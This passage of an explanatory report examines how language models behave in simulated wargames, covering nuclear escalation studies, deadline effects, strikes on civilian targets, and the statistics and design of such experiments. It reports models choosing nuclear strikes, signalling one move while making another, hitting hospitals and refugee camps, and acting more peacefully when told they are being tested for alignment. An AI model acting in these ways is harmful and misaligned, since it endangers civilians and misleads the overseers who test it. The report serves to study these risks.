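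The tournament has two scenarios in the commercial simulation *Command Professional Edition*, one between carrier strike groups and one with drone swarms. After a game, players can discuss the data with a language model to find their mistakes. The tournament runs from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so it has no final result yet.

The final standings will be better evidence about the best human players than about the AI. According to MeriTalk's *Marine Corps’ New ‘Fight Club’ Pits Humans Against AI* (2026), competitors must complete at least five games in each scenario, and only their five highest scores in each will count. They may play more if enough software licences are available, which favours those who play the most games. Suppose a player's scores vary randomly around 50, with a standard deviation of 10. The player's best five scores would average about 50 after five games and about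 62 after 20, without any improvement in skill. Applicants with experience of the software also get preference, so the competitors will not be typical officers.

Repeated games will still help developers find the AI's weaknesses. If a player discovers a trick that beats it every time, they will learn that either its search missed a good reply or the simulation has a fault. But a commander in a real war cannot replay a battle, so each player's first game in each scenario would measure surprise better, particularly if players wrote down beforehand which attacks they expected. The organisers could then count how often the AI won with an attack the player had not listed, and ask naval officers which of those attacks would work at sea.

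## Do language models escalate, and what does a deadline do to them?

Language models have escalated in several published conflict games, but how far depends on the model, its assigned goal and the wording of the scenario. In the best-known experiment, one model held back in open-ended games against its rivals and lost every one, but it turned to nuclear weapons in games with a deadline and won three-quarters of them. The deadline probably contributed to this change, but the experiment cannot show how much, because most of the scenarios with deadlines also gave the model other reasons to escalate.

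### The experiments of 2024

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues designed a game that several later researchers have used. In each run, one language model played all eight invented countries, which interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models from three starting points (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

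Elbaum and Panter (2025) recount in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that all five models escalated at first and none de-escalated over the 14 days. The jumps in escalation followed no predictable pattern, and a few reached nuclear use. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only model not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and developers train it to produce more of what they rated highly.

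Rivera's game had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have behaved differently. *Human vs. Machine* compared models with 214 national security experts, but its players had no nuclear options. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) summarise that comparison cautiously, saying that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed. The models in Rivera's game and *Human vs. Machine* are now several generations old.

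### Payne's nuclear crisis game

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of two nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model also played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country, Alpha, had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while the other, Beta, had 347 warheads and a much larger army.

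Each turn, a model had to assess the situation and predict its rival's next move. It then chose a signal, which declared what it would do, and an action, which could differ from the signal. In the blockade, for example, the hostile navy could announce that it would let the convoy pass and then fire on it. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither saw the other's move before choosing its own.

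The actions formed a ladder of 30 options. Payne gave each one a number for scoring, but the models saw only descriptions in words.

| Score | Actions |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return to the positions held before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven non-nuclear options, from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signals, deployments, demonstrations and threats |
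| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes, mostly on military targets |
| 850 and 950 | Threats of a strategic nuclear strike, including on major cities |
| 1,000 | Nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population |

After each turn, the side that had chosen the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points ended the game. "Territory" stood for any kind of strategic advantage. A country that answered an invasion with sanctions therefore lost territory. This is rigid adjudication, and its rules build in the assumption that force usually brings an advantage.

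Payne also built accidents into the simulation. Any action at or above the level of nuclear signalling had a 5 to 15% chance of landing one to three steps higher on the escalation ladder than intended, and only the side that took the action knew it was an accident.

### GPT-5.2 with and without a deadline

Nine of the games were open-ended and could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve stopped after 12 to 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at that point won. The wins and losses in the table exclude games that a model played against itself.

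| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Won–lost, open-ended | 6–0 | 1–3 | 0–4 |
| Won–lost, with deadline | 2–4 | 3–5 | 6–2 |
| Average action score, open-ended | 187 | 183 | 78 |
| Average action score, with deadline | 198 | 180 | 200 |

In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 usually announced restrained moves and then made them, while its rivals escalated further and took territory. It reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use in one of these six games (17%), compared with all eight games with a deadline. These counts include its game against itself twice, once for each side.

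In one deadline game, a race for mineral deposits, the side with more territory after turn 15 would take everything. GPT-5.2 was behind Claude on the last turn. It wrote in its reasoning that "there is no future turn to recover", chose a limited nuclear strike, and won. In another game, a standoff with a limit of 12 turns, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. It had taken GPT-5.2's earlier restraint for weakness and expected at most a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic strike, which was enough to win outright under the scoring rules.

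The nuclear figures are unlikely to be due to luck. If the nine cases had fallen at random among the fourteen plays, a split as lopsided as one and eight would occur about three times in a thousand, though this calculation treats the plays as independent, which the two sides of one game are not. But the average scores of Claude and Gemini hardly changed between the two kinds of game. The experiment is therefore evidence that one model became more forceful in games with a deadline, but little evidence that language models in general do.

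### Was it the deadline?

Payne used different scenarios for the games with and without a deadline. The open-ended games were about the confidence of allies and the rise of a rival power, while the deadline games used four other scenarios. He concedes in a footnote that he therefore cannot fully isolate the effect of time, but he thinks the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make the deadline the likely cause of the difference.

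The scenario texts give reason for further doubt. The two open-ended briefings do not mention nuclear weapons. In one deadline scenario, the briefing says that the enemy may launch a nuclear attack within hours and that only decisive nuclear action can prevent destruction. Another says that the player's government faces overthrow and that, despite the nuclear taboo, "all options must be considered". In the standoff, Alpha is told that it must rely on nuclear deterrence because its army is weaker. A model might well have used nuclear weapons after reading these briefings even with 40 turns.

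The race for minerals is better evidence for a deadline effect, because its briefing mentions neither nuclear weapons nor national survival. GPT-5.2 still reached the level of nuclear use in both of its games there. But the briefing also made the race winner-take-all, which makes being slightly behind worse. Payne mentions that in early rounds with no enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 tended to back away from the threatened nuclear attack. Those rounds would be a closer comparison, but he gives no figures for them, and the nine open-ended games do not include that scenario.

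Jensen and colleagues provide a rough check on how much the wording could have mattered. They asked GPT-5.2 and seven other models to recommend one of five responses to a crisis, with and without added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. With the added sentences, GPT-5.2 recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often, by 4.2 percentage points. That increase is far smaller than the change in Payne's games, so alarming words alone probably do not explain that change. But sentences added to a single question may have less effect than a briefing that a model receives throughout a game.

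The three worst outcomes in Payne's games are also poor evidence about deadlines. All three were all-out nuclear attacks in games with a time limit, but only Gemini chose one deliberately. GPT-5.2 carried out the other two after choosing less severe actions, a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, which the accident rule turned into attacks on cities. Gemini attacked on turn 4 of a possible 15, in the scenario where players were told to strike first. GPT-5.2's final warning came on turn 5 in the same scenario, so neither model was near the last turn.

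Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns in a game, not the time for each turn, so the models did not have to think any faster. His results therefore don't show what a model would recommend if a commander wanted an answer in ten seconds, or how people decide under time pressure.

The games also stopped at the deadline, so a side that fired on the last turn never had to face retaliation, fallout or its allies' reaction. If a player is certain to lose by holding back and has nothing to fear after the final turn, firing is the obvious way to win. In a real conflict, the war continues after a deadline such as the day the island's fuel runs out. A fairer test would score the country's condition some turns after the deadline and tell the models so in advance.

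### What the 95% counts

Reports of Payne's study often quote a figure of 95% but disagree about what it measures. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), from Payne's own university, applies it to signals and threats. Other commentators apply it to the actual use of tactical nuclear weapons. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne as writing that tactical nuclear weapons were deployed in almost all the games.

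The confusion starts in the paper, where Payne gives 95% in one place as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals and in another as the share with tactical nuclear use. Both figures could be right, as each would mean 20 of the 21 games and both are compatible with the separate rates for the three models.

The figure for nuclear use needs more caution, because Payne counts any action that scores 450 or more. The two strategic threats score 850 and 950, so a side could cross that threshold without firing anything. The rules gave these threats their full effect on territory only after somebody had used a nuclear weapon, and Payne notes three occasions when a side made one without that effect. An accident could also raise a lesser threat above the threshold. It is therefore safer to treat 95% as an upper limit on the share of games in which somebody deliberately fired a nuclear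 weapon. The same caution applies to GPT-5.2's eight out of eight, since its highest actions in the two standoff games were threats.

### No concessions

No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any of them took was a return to the positions held before the crisis, which they chose 45 times, about 7% of their choices. Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming".

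The game's rules explain some of this behavior. A concession handed territory to the other side, and every briefing described weakness or failure as a disaster. The scoring gave no credit for a settlement, so giving up a strip of border to prevent a nuclear war counted only as a loss, whereas President Kennedy could count the avoided war as a success in 1962.

Payne also concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred these models. After one side took a nuclear action of any kind, including a signal, the other reduced its level of force 25% of the time. For actions at or above the threshold for tactical nuclear use, the main text gives 18%, while a table in the appendix gives 4 cases out of 28, or 14%. But according to the appendix, neither side saw the other's signal until the turn was over, so a warning could not stop the move it was aimed at. Backing down afterwards would also have meant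 losing territory.

No humans played Payne's game, so nobody knows whether people would have conceded more. The American officials whose games Pauly studied were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, but they played under different rules.

### Training text or the goal of the game?

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) trace the escalation to the models' training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy deal mostly with threats, commitment and resolve, and few writers have explained how to end a limited nuclear war or accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. They express their doubts in private meetings whose records never reach a training set. Panda and Reddie present this explanation as plausible and acknowledge that reasoning about how models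 weigh such material is very uncertain.

League and Dawson offer a different explanation in a September 2026 essay for War on the Rocks. They simulated a crisis over an old border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. The AI players could write any move and set their own aims. The countries made nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The researchers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

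League and Dawson suggest that escalation depends on the game's objectives rather than the model's disposition, but they ran each version only a few times and say their results cannot settle the matter. Their games also differed from Payne's in having neither set goals nor a menu of moves, and they do not know which difference mattered. But players wrote their own moves in both the second and third versions, so the menu cannot explain why those two versions differed. That comparison suggests that the goal matters.

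Payne's results show that the goal alone does not explain how far models escalate. In the scenario about allies, Claude and Gemini threatened a strategic strike within a 16-turn game. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

Payne suspects that human feedback taught GPT-5.2 to hold back unless defeat was certain. This is consistent with Rivera's game, where GPT-4-Base, which had no such training, escalated most. But human feedback is a common part of training, so it does not explain why GPT-5.2 held back when the rival models did not. Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can check his explanation.

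*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) compared nine models, giving each the same goal and options. Each model advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a fixed game. The instructions said that Alpha's leaders expected to win, that only Alpha had nuclear weapons and that the enemy could not retaliate. The table shows how often five of the models launched a nuclear attack, out of 30 runs in English for each case.

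| | Alpha is losing | The sides are level | Alpha is winning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |

Launching gained Alpha nothing when it was already winning. Opus never launched in that case and GPT-5.2 always did, so the instruction to win does not determine the result alone. The test also weakens two of Payne's conclusions about GPT-5.2. Payne thought that certain defeat overcame its restraint, but here it launched while far ahead. He also thought that it retained some reluctance to destroy the enemy completely, since it never deliberately chose the top of his escalation ladder. Touchent's version made that choice much easier by ruling out retaliation and presenting the decision as a move in an academic game. Because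 every decision came in the last round, the test cannot show what the same model would have done earlier.

Touchent mainly studied the effect of language, and his results give some support to the training-text explanation. With a Japanese prompt, Sonnet's launch rate while winning fell from 40% to zero, and Gemini Pro's fell from 53% to 13%. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on the victims, though he could not inspect the models' training data. Most of the other models launched nearly every time, regardless of language.

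In a further experiment, Sonnet received an English prompt and an instruction on which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. With no instruction on how to reason, it had launched in only 40%. Telling it to reason in English, which it would normally have done anyway, therefore had about as large an effect as switching the instruction from English to Japanese.

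*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) also found that wording mattered. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, played a dispute among allies over Greenland. They escalated in 10.7% of rounds under neutral instructions, 10.9% under instructions that cited binding international law, and 28.6% under instructions that primed them for coercion. All eight escalated more when primed for coercion than under neutral instructions. Escalation in this game meant steps such as economic pressure or leaving the alliance, so the figures are not comparable with Payne's.

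Models are much less likely to recommend nuclear weapons when they answer a single question and have no rival to beat. In the test by Jensen and colleagues, which covered 76 crisis scenarios, the eight models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Each chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation in 58% of its answers, so at least one leading model often chooses restraint when that is an option.

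A rate per answer will always look smaller than a rate per game, because a game contains many decisions. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, just under half of the games would include one. That is still well below 95%, even allowing for the doubts about that figure. Playing against a rival, or the rules of Payne's game, seems to make models more forceful than they are when answering questions.

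The most likely account combines the two explanations. A goal of winning makes force worthwhile, and a model's training affects how readily it uses force to reach that goal. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both 2024 studies, is more cautious. Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* quotes her as saying that AI seemed to understand escalation but not de-escalation, and that "we don't really know why that is."

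Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Payne's game, and newer models have since replaced all three that he tested. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) notes that relatively few controlled experiments have tested how time horizons affect language models. Separating the explanations would take many runs that change the goal, the menu, the deadline or the model one at a time. Until somebody does this, a military should not assume that a model restrained in one game will be restrained in another.

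### Can users reduce escalation?

If wording can make models more aggressive, it should also be able to calm them. Elbaum and Panter tested this in July 2025 with a simplified version of Rivera's game that kept the eight countries, the 14 days and the neutral starting point. They used Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to restrain. Each country received points for its actions, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

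Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, from 1 to 0.01 reduced the average escalation score by 48%. The researchers then returned the temperature to 1 and added fewer than 50 words to the model's instructions, which were about 1,800 words long. Adding a summary of research on escalation reduced the score by 8%. Telling the model to write down how it would balance its aims against the risk of an unwanted response reduced it by 28%, and telling it to write down ways to de-escalate reduced it by 57%. With that last instruction, nuclear actions no longer appeared in any of the ten runs.

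Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. It used one small model, and even with the best instruction the countries ended the two weeks with a substantial escalation score. As they acknowledge, the score also ignored whether each country achieved its aims. A country that gave in to every demand would therefore have scored very well. The experiment did not measure whether the model avoided needless escalation while still defending the island, which a commander needs to know.

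Asking a model to reflect on risk may not be enough to prevent escalation when its briefing rewards force. Payne's game required the models to assess the danger of miscalculation before every move. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of further escalation, then threatened a strategic strike in the same turn. The de-escalation instruction was more specific, and researchers could easily add it to Payne's scenarios.

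The effect of such a small change is also concerning, because an officer could just as easily remove the 50 words or replace them with an instruction to win. Staffs that use these models should therefore treat any change to the instructions as a change to the system.

### Strikes on civilians

A model can also do harm without escalating, by choosing unlawful targets in a war that has already begun. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) adapted Rivera's game to measure this. Six invented countries fought an air war for 14 turns and chose up to three actions each turn from a menu of 30. The menu included strikes on military targets, civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. International humanitarian law forbids deliberate attacks on civilian targets, while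 attacks on dual-use targets require a judgment about whether the military gain justifies the harm.

Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models. At least one country struck a civilian target in about a sixth of the runs with Gemini 2.5, a third with GPT-4o and two-thirds with Llama 3.1. Llama's runs averaged 3.47 such strikes, and Gemini's averaged 0.90. These strikes were a small share of all actions, since six countries with three actions a turn could take 252 actions in a run. But a staff that receives hundreds of suggested targets would still have to find the few unlawful ones.

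The three models each struck dual-use targets about 15 to 17 times per run, with no significant difference between them. A buyer who compared the models only on clear violations would miss these strikes, which are more numerous and need a lawyer's judgment. The average number of civilian deaths expected per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

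Drinkall based the expected deaths for each type of attack on a few past examples, so the numbers are useful for comparing models but not for predicting casualties. The menu may also have prompted some of the strikes, because it listed a refugee camp alongside an airbase as a target. A real planning tool should not offer such a target, but it could do so by mistake, for example by labeling a hospital as a command post. Drinkall's game could not test for that error because it labeled every target correctly.

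## What can a thousand runs by AI players prove?

A thousand runs can measure precisely how one language model plays one version of a game. They are much weaker evidence about how other models would play it, and weaker still about people, because every run repeats that model's biases. Researchers can learn more from the same computing time if they spread the runs over several models and several versions of the game, and have people play some of those versions too.

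Suppose an AI admiral fires on the neutral convoy in 700 of 1,000 runs. The usual margin of error is about three percentage points, so the model's long-run rate under those instructions is probably between 67 and 73%. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) compares this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise but wrong weight.

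### From 1,000 runs to five observations

Survey statisticians have long dealt with a similar problem. Ten interviews on one street tell a pollster less about a country than ten in different towns, because neighbours resemble one another. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise average. For *n* runs in total, with *m* runs per model and a correlation *ρ* between runs of the same model, it is:

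effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

To see why, let the result of a single run have variance *σ*². The sum of *m* independent results has variance *mσ*². If every two runs have correlation *ρ*, each run adds a further *ρσ*² for each of the other *m* − 1 runs, so the total is *mσ*²(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*). The correlation therefore multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, and dividing *m* by this factor gives the number of independent runs that would give an equally precise average.

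The statistician Leslie Kish proposed the formula for surveys on intuitive grounds. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999) later derived it from a statistical model in *A model based justification of Kish’s formula for design effects* and found it conservative, so the real loss of information may be somewhat smaller. When *ρ* is 1, each group counts as a single observation, as PlasmoGenEpi's *The Design Effect* explains for survey sites.

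With *ρ* at 0.2, the formula gives:

| Design | Total runs | Effective sample size |
|---|---:|---:|
| One model, 10 runs | 10 | 3.6 |
| One model, 100 runs | 100 | 4.8 |
| One model, 1,000 runs | 1,000 | 5.0 |
| Ten models, 10 runs each | 100 | 36 |
| Ten models, 100 runs each | 1,000 | 48 |

When a single model is run 1,000 times, the last 900 runs add almost nothing. Spreading just 100 runs over ten models is worth about seven times as much as all 1,000 runs of one.

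A correlation of 0.2 is not especially high. It would arise if half of all models fired on the convoy in about 72% of their runs and the other half in about 28%. The launch rates Touchent reported for five models differed far more. The models' rates when the two sides were level imply a correlation of about 0.75, at which 1,000 runs of one model would give little more information than one observation.

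These figures apply when the question is about language models in general. A staff that wants to know only how its own model behaves, in the same version and with the same instructions, can count all 1,000 runs. It can also use a long series of runs without failures to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate in that scenario.

The ten-model figures are valid only if the models are independent, and they are not. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A panel of the best models may therefore be less varied than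 it looks.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found something similar when 15 models made rough numerical estimates. Repeated answers from one model scattered independently around that model's average, but different models' averages were wrong in the same direction. The errors of two models correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less affected by extreme values. Similar training text or mistakes in the answer key could explain this.

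Even a correlation of 0.1 between runs of different models cuts the effective sample size of the ten-model design from 48 to about 9, because each run then shares some of its error with the 900 runs of the other models. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that classified software were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations. That estimate is based on agreement between answers, and accurate models agree partly because they are right. None of these studies measured wargames, so anyone who runs a large set of AI games should estimate the correlations within and between models from the results and report both.

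The runs usually share a referee as well. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) replayed 378 recorded actions from nine games with the dice held fixed, so that only the rulings could change a result. When AI referees set the odds freely, ruling again on the same actions changed 14 to 16% of the outcomes. When they were given a rulebook figure that they could adjust, only 3 to 6% changed. A panel of four AI referees reached a different outcome from the rulebook in 40 cases, but most of the changes cancelled out and the number of successes moved by only 8. A success rate would hide those changes, which could matter because one of the exercise's published findings rested on just 15 rulings. The preprint measures how consistent the referees were, not whether they were right. A referee that always underestimates mines could be perfectly consistent and still bias all 1,000 runs.

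### An experiment to separate the causes

More runs of the existing games would not settle why models escalate, because those games differ in several ways. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one scenario, varying whether players receive a goal and whether they choose from a menu. A fuller experiment would add the deadline, several models and human players.

In the blockade game, half of the players could receive a goal, such as ending the blockade on their own terms, while the rest decide for themselves what they want. Half would choose moves from a menu, and half would write their moves freely. Every game would stop after turn 12, but only half of the players would know this in advance. A factorial design combines these three choices in every possible way, which gives eight versions of the game.

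Everything else has to stay the same, including the forces, the referee, the model versions and any mention of nuclear weapons. Each model should play both sides equally often. Elbaum and Panter describe an earlier benchmark in which models acted most aggressively when they represented the United States, so invented countries would be safer than real ones.

Free-text moves have no ready-made escalation score. The organisers could rewrite all the moves, including those from the menu, in the same plain style and have two people score each one without knowing which version it came from. Otherwise, a difference between menu and free text might come from the scoring.

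Testing the combinations matters because one factor may have little effect without another. Suppose these are the shares of runs with a nuclear strike, with invented numbers:

| | No known deadline | Known deadline |
|---|---:|---:|
| **No assigned goal** | 10% | 12% |
| **Assigned goal** | 30% | 80% |

The deadline matters in this example mainly because the players have something to win before it. A researcher who started from the top left and changed one thing at a time would miss this, finding that the goal adds 20 points and the deadline 2. They would then expect a rate of 32% with both, but the actual rate is 80%.

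With ten models and 25 runs of each version, the experiment needs 2,000 runs. Its comparisons between versions would be more reliable than its escalation rates, because a model that fires readily tends to do so in all eight versions, and much of that tendency cancels out when the versions are compared. The remaining uncertainty is whether a change affects other models in the same way. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) is a useful precedent. Chupilkin asked 20 models about every combination of five features of a possible war, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, and collected 12,800 answers. He based his margins of error on the differences among the 20 models rather than treating the answers as 12,800 independent observations.

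Human players are the main expense. Assigning twenty teams to each of the eight versions would take 160 teams. Any given feature would be present in half of their games, so researchers could compare 80 teams with 80 and detect a difference of about 22 percentage points four times out of five. Testing only the mildest and most provocative versions would take 40 teams, but would reliably detect only differences of about 44 points or more. Even this smaller experiment would improve on Payne's games, which had no human players.

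The main patterns would point to different explanations:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| An assigned goal increases escalation in most models, with a menu or without | Escalation depends largely on what the game asks for |
| A menu increases escalation, with or without an assigned goal | The list of options prompts moves that players would not otherwise make |
| A deadline increases escalation only when players have an assigned goal | Players use force because they see a last chance to win |
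| Some models escalate more than others in all eight versions, and the version matters little | The models differ in disposition |
| All models escalate much more than people in every version | The models have something in common, possibly their training text |
| Human teams respond to the changes as the models do | The game encourages escalation in people too |

Several of these could be true at once. Payne has some reason to expect models to differ in disposition. In an earlier tournament of repeated games, which included almost 32,000 decisions but models from only a few developers, OpenAI's models remained cooperative even when rivals exploited them, while Google's Gemini was ruthless.

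The fifth pattern would not prove that texts on nuclear strategy caused the escalation, since the models were also trained in similar ways. To test that, researchers would have to train copies of one model on different texts and have the copies play the same game.

### Checking AI players against something else

An experiment of this kind can explain why games differ. To show that AI players behave like the leaders they represent, researchers also need a comparison from outside the model, and every available comparison has a serious weakness.

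The quickest check is to ask specialists whether the play looks plausible, as Wolfe did with the AI that played Russia. This catches obvious mistakes, but it favours familiar behaviour, and specialists may disagree, as they did about RAND's Ivan K. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test, in which raters try to tell a model's answers from a person's. A model could pass this test by writing like an admiral, even if few admirals would make the same choices.

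Comparing AI players' decisions with what leaders did in past crises is a less firm test than it seems, because the models' training data includes accounts of those crises. In a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. An AI player that orders a naval blockade in a replay of the Cuban missile crisis may likewise be repeating what Kennedy did. Changing the names helps little if the model can still identify the crisis.

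League and Dawson suggest starting with the exact historical record and changing it step by step until the model's choices differ from what happened. In one version of the Cuban crisis, for example, all the missiles could already be on the island. A blockade would have lost much of its purpose, so a model that still ordered one would probably be repeating memorised history. This method can expose memorised behaviour, but there is no record of what Kennedy would have done in the altered crisis.

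*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* compares general patterns instead of replaying a single crisis. It matches the models' actions with categories in a database of international crises and looks at territorial disputes between superpowers from 1945 to 2015. This makes it harder for a model to copy one famous decision. But someone must decide which historical acts correspond to which game moves, and the database has no war between two countries that both rely on AI advisers.

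Comparing models with human players avoids the problem of known history if the scenario is new. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gives models the same briefings and choices as people who took part in crisis simulations. Researchers still have to check the cases where models and people differ. Hullman and colleagues cite a study of 156 psychology and management experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people. Depending on the model, they also produced effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Models' answers also tend to vary less than people's, so a thousand runs might not include a decision as reckless as one a real officer could make.

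A small human sample can help correct a large set of AI runs. Suppose the AI fires in 60% of 1,000 versions of the blockade. Officers play 40 of these, chosen at random, and fire in half of them, while the AI fires in 70% of the same 40. Subtracting this 20-point gap from 60% gives an estimate of 40% for officers over the whole set. If the AI and the officers disagreed in 16 of the 40 cases, the margin of error on the gap would be about 19 points, and more AI runs would not reduce it. The correction is valid only for blockades like those the officers played, and it might be badly wrong for a nuclear crisis.

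*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) expresses the gap between simulated and human answers as a number of people. The method adds simulated replies to survey questions with known human answers until the margin of error is so narrow that it misses the human average too often. The best of the eight models tested was worth about 58 people on questions of public opinion. On school mathematics, all eight were worth about 20 or fewer. Newer models may do better, but the method needs a set of similar questions that people have already answered, and no such set exists for leaders in a nuclear war.

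A model cannot remember the answer to a question about an event that has not yet happened. Asking about past events and hoping that the model has not read about them is a poor substitute, as Spiro (2026) shows in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. Spiro gave three models 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were known and flagged 27% because all three models were almost certain and right, which suggested that they had seen the answers. The forecasts were scored by the squared gap between probability and outcome, so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On the remaining questions, the models scored between 0.21 and 0.25, while a crowd of human forecasters scored 0.10.

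The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the filter removed only questions they had got right. They were also older models. The three models' errors correlated at 0.77, which Spiro takes as a sign that they work almost as a single forecaster. Part of that correlation is automatic, since any two unsure forecasters will both have given too high a probability if the event does not happen. But the three models clearly provided less than three independent opinions.

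Even a good forecasting record would be little evidence of how well a model can forecast a war between major powers. Such wars are rare, and a single outcome cannot show whether an estimate of 20% was right. A model that answers forecasting questions well may still play the role of an admiral badly.

For small games, researchers can compare a model's play with a mathematical solution, as League and Dawson also propose. In the game with one brigade and two coasts, Blue should guard the north 5 times in 12, or about 417 times in 1,000. An enemy could exploit a model that guarded the north 900 times. This comparison measures how well a model plays games simple enough to solve, but not whether a real commander would do any better.

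All of these checks can also give misleading results, because models may recognise a test and behave differently in it. When Chupilkin told 20 models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, their average willingness to start a war fell from about 21 to 7 on a 100-point scale.

### Is a game without people a wargame?

Panda and Reddie regard games played entirely by AI as a "category error". They see a wargame as a way to study how people think under pressure, and its most useful data as the players' reasons, habits and arguments. After the game, players can explain what they noticed and why they changed their minds. A computer's search for the best move leaves all this out, however many times it is repeated. They would use language models to write scenarios, help referees and analyse notes, while people keep making the decisions.

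League and Dawson want to widen the definition from human thinking to any decision-maker's thinking. They expect people and AI systems to make future decisions together, so a game without the AI would omit part of what it is meant to study. They also argue that a state could gain an advantage by knowing which models its adversary uses and what advice those models tend to give. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which they want to include in the large research programme they propose, though that does not weaken their argument.

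The two sides agree that games between AI players reveal more about the models than about how people would fight. Panda and Reddie also accept that studying the models is legitimate. The two sides' disagreement over the word "wargame" matters less than whether knowledge about the models will help anyone prepare for a war. It will help little if commanders ignore the models' advice, or if developers replace the model before the crisis. Predicting how an adversary's AI will behave is especially doubtful, because a different version or a few added instructions could change its behaviour, and the adversary has good reason to keep both secret.

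In *Position*, Matlin (2026) takes a stricter view, arguing that no game that relies on language models should inform government planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without a safety case. A safety case is a documented, auditable argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For now, Matlin argues, open-ended games should be used to stress-test AI agents that influence decisions. This is a sound use of many runs, since one dangerous recommendation reveals a fault in an agent, just as one failed run in a sweep exposes a bad plan. But a ban on informing planning seems too broad if it stops a staff from checking an idea that came up in an AI game. If the AI admiral mines the channel behind the first convoy, for example, the staff can ask its own engineers whether that would work.

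To test how much AI advice matters in practice, researchers could add games played by the AI alone to Rautenbach's comparison of human teams with and without an AI adviser. Suppose the teams without an adviser fired on the convoy in 20% of games and the AI alone in 70%. If the teams with an adviser fired in about 20%, a planner could learn most of what matters about that decision by studying people. If they fired in about 70%, the adviser would largely be making the decision. If they fired in 85%, a planner would have had no warning of it from either the human games or the AI games.

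## How are AI agents tested before a commander relies on them?

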